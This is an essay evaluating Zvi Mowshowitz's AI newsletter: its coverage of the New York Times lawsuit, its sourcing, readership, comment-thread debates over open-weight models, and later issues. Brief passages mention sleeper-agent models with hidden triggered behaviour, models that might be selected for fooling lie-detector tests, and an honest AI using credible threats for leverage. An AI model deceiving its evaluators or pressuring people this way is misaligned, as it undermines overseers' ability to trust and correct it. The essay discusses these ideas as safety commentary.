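Ziniti called the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI the best case yet that generative AI infringes copyright. The Times was the largest proprietary source in Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used to train GPT. The complaint set the newspaper's articles beside nearly identical output from the model. Mowshowitz agreed that the Times was the right plaintiff and had the right argument. He thought "your outputs copy us" was a much stronger claim than "your inputs come from us".

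Mowshowitz was less impressed by the complaint's examples of copying. After what he called a quick look, he wrote that the Times had not said exactly how it produced them, and he suspected that someone had asked for the articles. He then quoted the economist Kevin Bryan, who argued that a language model is too small to store all its training text. On Bryan's account, the model could reproduce a few famous pieces, such as the paper's review of Guy Fieri's restaurant in Times Square, because other websites had copied their paragraphs so many times. But Bryan was describing a model continuing an article from its previous paragraph, which is different from asking for the article by name. Mowshowitz did not return to the question of how the Times got its examples.

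Ziniti thought OpenAI should settle. Mowshowitz replied that if the Times would accept a reasonable price, the two sides would probably have agreed already, since OpenAI had paid Politico for its articles. He disagreed with her most clearly about the claim that false quotations were damaging the newspaper, such as Bing allegedly saying that the Times had published an article linking orange juice to lymphoma. He thought the claim was flimsy, had nothing to do with copyright and weakened the good arguments around it. He expected the Times to win without a settlement, but thought the price mattered more than who won.

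His discussion of the Times case never uses the phrase "fair use", the rule in American law that allows some copying without permission and OpenAI's main defence. Answering a tweet about Google's scanning of millions of books, he treats the project as an obvious violation of the publishers' rights. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the scanning and the display of short extracts were fair use, and anyone forecasting the Times case needed to consider that ruling. His objection to Google's separate plan to sell whole books is easier to defend. He mostly responded to the sources he had, and one of them, Ziniti's thread, set out the plaintiff's case clearly.

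In spring 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, allowed the newspaper's main infringement claims to go ahead.

### What he had not read or tried

Mowshowitz said so when he had not read or listened to something he included. He recommended Patel's interview with Paul Christiano without having heard it. AI #36 also includes a long survey of alignment research by a group in China. He printed its abstract and said that he had no time to look at the paper in detail but had saved it and might read it later. The survey divides the field into "forward" alignment (training a system to behave as intended) and "backward" alignment (checking the result and governing its use). He found this division promising and asked what other people made of the paper.

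He called ChatGPT's new combined tools a big change, though he did not yet have access to them. He planned to try Phind, a coding assistant whose makers claimed it beat GPT-4, the next time he wrote code. He had Tyler Cowen's new book about great economists on his Kindle, partly because users of the prediction market Manifold thought he should check it out. An article in *The Spectator* was behind a paywall, so he judged it from its author's summary on Twitter.

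These admissions help readers weigh the recommendations by distinguishing an endorsement of Christiano from one of the interview. He was not always so explicit. AI #36 reports a YouGov poll in which 83 per cent of the British public said that governments should make AI companies prove their models safe before release. The AI Safety Communications Centre paid for the poll. Mowshowitz's source is a tweet, and the issue does not give the wording of the question. He evidently knew how much the wording could matter, since he joked about starting a polling section called "Well When You Put It That Way".

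### What the method kept and what it missed

Arguments on Twitter are hard to find again a month later. Mowshowitz often copied out both sides of an exchange and put his reply directly underneath, so readers could check the original words against what people said about them. Under *AI #40*, for example, a commenter disputed Andrew Critch's interpretation of a remark by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had described humanity as a small stepping stone on the universe's path. The commenter pointed out that the remark "literally says nothing about human extinction being good".

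But the method favoured people who tweet. Srinivas could get into the newsletter with a passing complaint, while a researcher who published a careful paper and never posted about it needed someone else to bring it to Mowshowitz's attention. Mowshowitz did try to correct for one kind of bias. According to his later guide, he kept following people he disagreed with so that he knew what "the other half" was thinking, and relied on them to pass on important posts from accounts too obnoxious to follow. This gave him a range of opinions, but still mostly from people on Twitter.

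He also judged everything himself, and he did it quickly. In the AB-331 item, he pasted the same paragraph, about notifying people affected by a decision, twice in a row. Sometimes he gave a verdict without a reason. When Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, used AI to make robocalls in languages he does not speak, Mowshowitz wrote that this seemed "pretty not great". Dave Orr, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, asked him why. Orr thought Adams should disclose the fake voice, but that faking a voice with its owner's happy participation was about the best case possible.

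Orr also thought Mowshowitz relied too much on Patrick McKenzie, one of his favourite sources. *Monthly Roundup #12*, a general post from 14 November 2023 outside the AI series, had four items from McKenzie, and Orr suggested in a comment a limit of one McKenzie link per post. He wrote that McKenzie was interesting but niche, and that people who wanted stories about banking systems probably followed him already.

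In his own Twitter guide, Mowshowitz warns that posts on subjects a reader doesn't care about are in effect spam, which somewhat supports Orr. But a digest is useful partly because it brings people things they would never have followed. One McKenzie item in that roundup was about banks letting customers pay to get the money from a cheque immediately. Mowshowitz added that customers would be most eager to pay when they suspected the cheque would bounce, which ought to make the service a bad deal for the bank.

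In the AI issues, McKenzie appeared mostly as a commentator on AI, and Orr's objection applies less to him in that role. *AI #44* quotes him twice in one item about Harvard's lawyers, who suggested that ChatGPT had written the plagiarism complaint against the university's president.

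## Who read the newsletter, and what part did it play?

It is unclear how many people read the newsletter in late 2023. On the About page of his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz lists his hourly consulting fee but not his number of subscribers. The blog's entry in Reletter, a commercial index of newsletters, shows it at 99th and 95th place in Substack's charts at some later date, but also gives no subscriber count. The best figures from the time are the votes and comments on LessWrong, though people also read him elsewhere.

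### Votes on LessWrong

The newsletter did respectably by that measure. AI #35 received 66 points and 10 comments. In the same few days, Paul Christiano's post on responsible scaling policies got 221 points and Holden Karnofsky's got 200, with 33 comments each. AI #35 ranked ninth among the 50 posts that appeared on the forum in the 65 hours from Christiano's post to Karnofsky's.

AI #35's length probably held its score down. LessWrong estimated a reading time of 55 minutes, against 6 for Christiano's post and 8 for Karnofsky's. It also covered dozens of unrelated items, so readers could not vote for a single argument as they could with Christiano's post. Mowshowitz's review of *Going Infinite*, which had a single subject, scored much higher that week. The known scores for the quarter's issues all fall between 45 and 67, which suggests that a steady group of regular readers voted for the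 series regardless of content.

The points leave out everyone who read the issue elsewhere. Substack emailed each issue to subscribers, who could read it without visiting a website or opening a LessWrong account. According to the About page of Don't Worry About the Vase, Substack is the primary version, paying subscribers get nothing extra, and anyone may reprint a post with credit and a link. Other writers also send Mowshowitz readers. Jason Collins, for example, recommends him alongside Scott Alexander on the Jason Collins blog, another Substack newsletter.

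Reading by email had one disadvantage. Mowshowitz often corrected a post after publishing it, and the emailed copy kept the mistakes.

### What readers did with an issue

LessWrong commenters were probably more expert and more argumentative than the average subscriber, and some read very closely. In *AI #37*, Mowshowitz passed on a blogger's view that the Chinese survey of alignment research treated alignment as an incidental engineering problem. The blogger rated its level of concern at 2.5 on a scale where Eliezer Yudkowsky was a 10. A reader objected that Yudkowsky was about 8.5, since a 10 should mean that alignment is impossible in principle. The same reader was delighted by Mowshowitz's rule that anyone testing an open-weight model must also try any cheap modification of it.

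Other readers used an issue to make their own arguments. Under *AI #35*, one argued that people worried about chatbots manipulating the public were focusing on the wrong threat. The reader said chatbots that could find the right words to manipulate someone were probably years away, but technology companies and intelligence agencies already had data on billions of cases of people forming impressions, which older kinds of AI could exploit. The reader thought this mistaken focus had led the AI safety community to badly misunderstand the industry's incentives.

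Mowshowitz often replied to comments, and his replies sometimes made a point more clearly than the issue had. In AI #32 he had used his Diplomacy games to argue that a lie detector would not protect people from a cleverer AI. A commenter pointed out that a player who cannot lie also benefits, because the others can trust him. Mowshowitz agreed and said this was what he had meant, since an AI that everyone knows to be honest can use credible threats and promises to get what it wants. Another thread under AI #32, with a reader who had been working on AI safety for two days, began on Substack and moved to LessWrong at Mowshowitz's request.

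Mowshowitz wanted his writing to start good discussions. He had spent a weekend writing four essays for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and in AI #32 he called them a bust, mostly because they had failed to do that.

### The dispute over open-weight models

The most substantial exchange in the comments on AI #32 was about whether to campaign against open-weight models. Mowshowitz believed that human survival depended on preventing sufficiently powerful ones. One commenter objected that this was the wrong issue to campaign on in 2023.

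The commenter expected AI to move quickly, though not overnight, from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In that case, open-weight models would lag behind the leading ones and not matter much to the outcome. The commenter also expected clear cases of misuse before superintelligence, and thought these would reduce enthusiasm for openness anyway. Meanwhile, the campaign was making the debate unusually tribal.

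Mowshowitz asked what the commenter thought would happen next if the leading developers did build superintelligence safely. He argued that others could soon copy it and nobody could do much to stop them. He also wanted the political groundwork ready before any serious misuse. He blamed the tribalism on advocates of open source, saying that most of them refused to compromise, would not admit any downside and attacked their critics' motives.

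The commenter replied that limits on training very large models would apply to Meta and Mistral, the main companies releasing open weights, as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter also said that campaigning against openness in particular made safety advocates look like bullies, and suspected that some of them liked the issue because it gave them obvious enemies, such as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

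Mowshowitz thought this plan was harder. He believed open models needed stricter limits, so a single rule for open and closed models would either be too weak for open ones or so strict that every large AI company would fight it. He preferred to fight only the open-source movement. Winning that fight would also stop closed companies from arguing that limits on them were pointless while anyone could download a rival model.

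They disagreed most about whether the advocates of openness could change their minds. Mowshowitz thought they would treat every release that did not cause a catastrophe as further proof they were right. He could not think of a prominent advocate who had named any evidence that would change their mind and leave most people alive. The commenter considered them reasonable people defending a norm that had worked for almost every earlier technology and still helped alignment researchers, and thought such people rally to their group when someone attacks it. The commenter advised Mowshowitz to assume that most people were about five times less open to abstract arguments than he was, and five times more responsive to what those around them believed.

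Mowshowitz made the stronger argument about law, because a rule written for closed models can easily have requirements that make no sense for open ones, and legislators then have to strengthen the rule or exempt open models. The commenter was more convincing about people, because Mowshowitz's evidence that the movement was unreasonable came largely from advocates he met online, and he read mostly Twitter, where the angriest members of any group are the easiest to find. The commenter said that advocates of openness likewise probably saw the worst arguments for AI safety because of how Twitter works.

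### Explaining AI to other audiences

Podcasts introduced Mowshowitz to people who would never have read 12,000 words a week. In the summer of 2023 he appeared on *EconTalk* with its host, the economist Russ Roberts, and discussed the "dial of progress", from a post he had written that June. Mowshowitz thought many supporters of economic growth saw attitudes to technology as a single dial, and opposed limits on AI, even if AI was unusually dangerous, because they feared that turning the dial down would slow everything else too. In November, after the Bletchley summit, he was a guest on *ChinaTalk*, Jordan Schneider's podcast about China and technology.

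Mowshowitz gave a long interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2024. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers, and some of the podcast's listeners were deciding whether to work at AI companies. He argued that people should not join one in the hope that a thoughtful person's presence would help. He thought this was probably a mistake even for someone completely trustworthy, and that people should not trust themselves to succeed at it. He didn't consider his view extreme, and said he had met reasonable people in the previous week who went further. He also explained new research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a particular cue triggers hidden bad behaviour.

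Nathan Labenz of *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast about AI, has hosted Mowshowitz more often than anyone else. The tenth appearance, *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, lasted more than three hours. Mowshowitz is described in the programme notes to *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* as an "information hyperprocessor" whose summaries help educated people keep up with the news, and in those to the eleventh appearance, *Pick Your Poison*, as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". Podcasts routinely praise their guests, so the eleven invitations are better evidence than these compliments that people in the field found him useful.

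Mowshowitz wanted people to use their own judgement rather than defer to his. In AI #32 he quoted a woman who had written that she was radically uncertain about AI, could not tell whether her fear was justified and felt unable to affect any of it. He sympathised, but told her that if she did not trust her own evaluation of the arguments, there was no authority she should trust instead. He added that he thought everyone could change the odds slightly. The advice is honest but hard to follow for someone who feels unable to evaluate the arguments.

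### Compared with other newsletters

Readers who wanted a shorter newsletter could choose the *AI Safety Newsletter*, from the Center for AI Safety, or *Import AI*, by Jack Clark. The *AI Safety Newsletter* came out roughly every two weeks and took minutes to read, usually with a few short articles and some links. Several staff members wrote it and mostly kept to explanation. Clark wrote *Import AI* alone, as Mowshowitz did his newsletter, but concentrated on a handful of research papers in each issue. He usually put his opinion in a separate passage headed "Why this matters", and he ended with a short piece of science fiction.

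In the first week of October 2023, both the *AI Safety Newsletter* and Mowshowitz's AI #32 covered a paper on representation engineering, a method of finding the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and adjusting them to change what the model does. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, had helped write the paper, and the newsletter explained the method as one of that issue's main stories. Mowshowitz printed the abstract and admitted that he had not had time for the technical details. He also passed on a warning that the method depends on people understanding the concepts, and so might fail on a system smarter than they are. His readers could quickly learn that the paper existed and why the method might not be enough, along with the rest of the week's news, but they needed the other newsletter to understand the paper.

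The other two newsletters also came from people who worked for organisations with a stake in the subject. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and the Center for AI Safety had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Mowshowitz worked for neither an AI company nor an AI safety organisation, and was free to be harsh about anyone. But he had strong views and no colleagues to check his work. On the About page of Don't Worry About the Vase, he now describes himself as a journalist and promises to correct errors when people report them. He also says that he cannot fully check everything at the speed he works, and is unsure whether he makes too many mistakes or too few. By "too few" he means that avoiding the last few errors might take more effort than it is worth, a typical view for a former trader.

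Mowshowitz lets sources declare a remark off the record after they have made it, as long as he has not already published it, whereas most journalists require them to say so in advance. This probably encourages people inside AI companies to talk to him, but it also lets them withdraw information that readers would have wanted to know.

### Too long and too partisan

Mowshowitz himself made the plainest complaint about the newsletter's length, in AI #41. He usually responded to the problem by helping readers skip material, sometimes by telling them not to read something. In AI #32 he linked to his long reply to Quintin Pope, a researcher who had won a prize in the Open Philanthropy contest, and said that some people should read it but most should not. Such guidance made a long issue easier to use, but readers still had to find out which parts they needed.

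The charge of partisanship was more serious. In AI #32, Mowshowitz reported that all six winning essays in the contest either put the risk of extinction from AI below 5 per cent or gave reasons to lower one's estimate. He first called this "really bad news", although he had then read only one of them in full. He did tell readers that he had entered and lost, and allowed that the judges might have wanted to see views they disagreed with. After reading Pope's essay he reconsidered, and wrote that he had learned far more from it than from the other essay that won a first prize.

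Mowshowitz still accused Pope of stating debatable claims as facts, but added that people with other views probably thought he himself did the same in reverse. He wrote that he tried to qualify his claims properly and assumed that Pope believed he was doing so too. Few partisans say this about themselves, but it did not make Mowshowitz much gentler with opponents in later issues.

Some readers thought he dismissed ideas too quickly. One commenter on AI #32 attacked his list of reasons for not relying on a lie detector to control AI. Mowshowitz had written the list in response to a joke by one of the detector's inventors, in which someone proposes asking an AI whether it will kill everyone. The commenter thought he had taken the joke too literally. In the commenter's view, a sensible person would ask the AI for a detailed plan for building a smarter and safer AI and use the detector to confirm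 that it believed every step. They would then repeat the process with the new system.

This was a fair answer to several items on the list. For example, an AI might honestly say that it would not kill everyone and still cause everyone's death indirectly, but asking for all the side effects of a plan could reveal that. It was a weaker answer to Mowshowitz's main objection. The commenter argued that a finished model is not trying to fool anything, since it learned only to predict text. Mowshowitz worried that people choosing between models could end up favouring those that fool the test, whether or not the models tried to.

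### The series after 2023

Mowshowitz can hardly have missed a week of the newsletter in three years. At one issue a week after AI #32, AI #195 would be due on 19 November 2026, and it came out that month.

The contents have kept their order too. According to the About page of Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, the weekly update still begins with the ways language models do and don't offer mundane utility, then covers everyday harms and benefits, new products and deals, and later the catastrophic risks and how people argue about them. He still marks the most important sections in bold.

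Mowshowitz now writes more than he did in 2023. AI #131, in August 2025, and AI #179, nearly a year later, each came out in two parts, so moving large stories to separate posts was no longer enough to keep the weekly issue to a single post. He usually publishes five posts a week, including those on other subjects, compared with an average of about two a week on AI in the last quarter of 2023. When he last appeared on The Cognitive Revolution, he said AI had finally become good enough at editing to be useful to him.

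His position on open-weight models has not changed either. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he discusses a proposal that would require AI developers to have a way to shut down their models. He thinks this is obviously a good idea, but points out that a successful company could afford the maximum fine of about $20 million a day. The proposal also uses past revenue to determine which models it covers, so a new model would be exempt on its first day, when he thinks it is most dangerous.

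Open-weight models would also be exempt, because nobody can switch off a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Mowshowitz complains that they are getting special treatment for being unsafe. The commenter under AI #32 had said that limits on training big models would automatically cover the open ones. Training limits could still do that, but this proposal would not.
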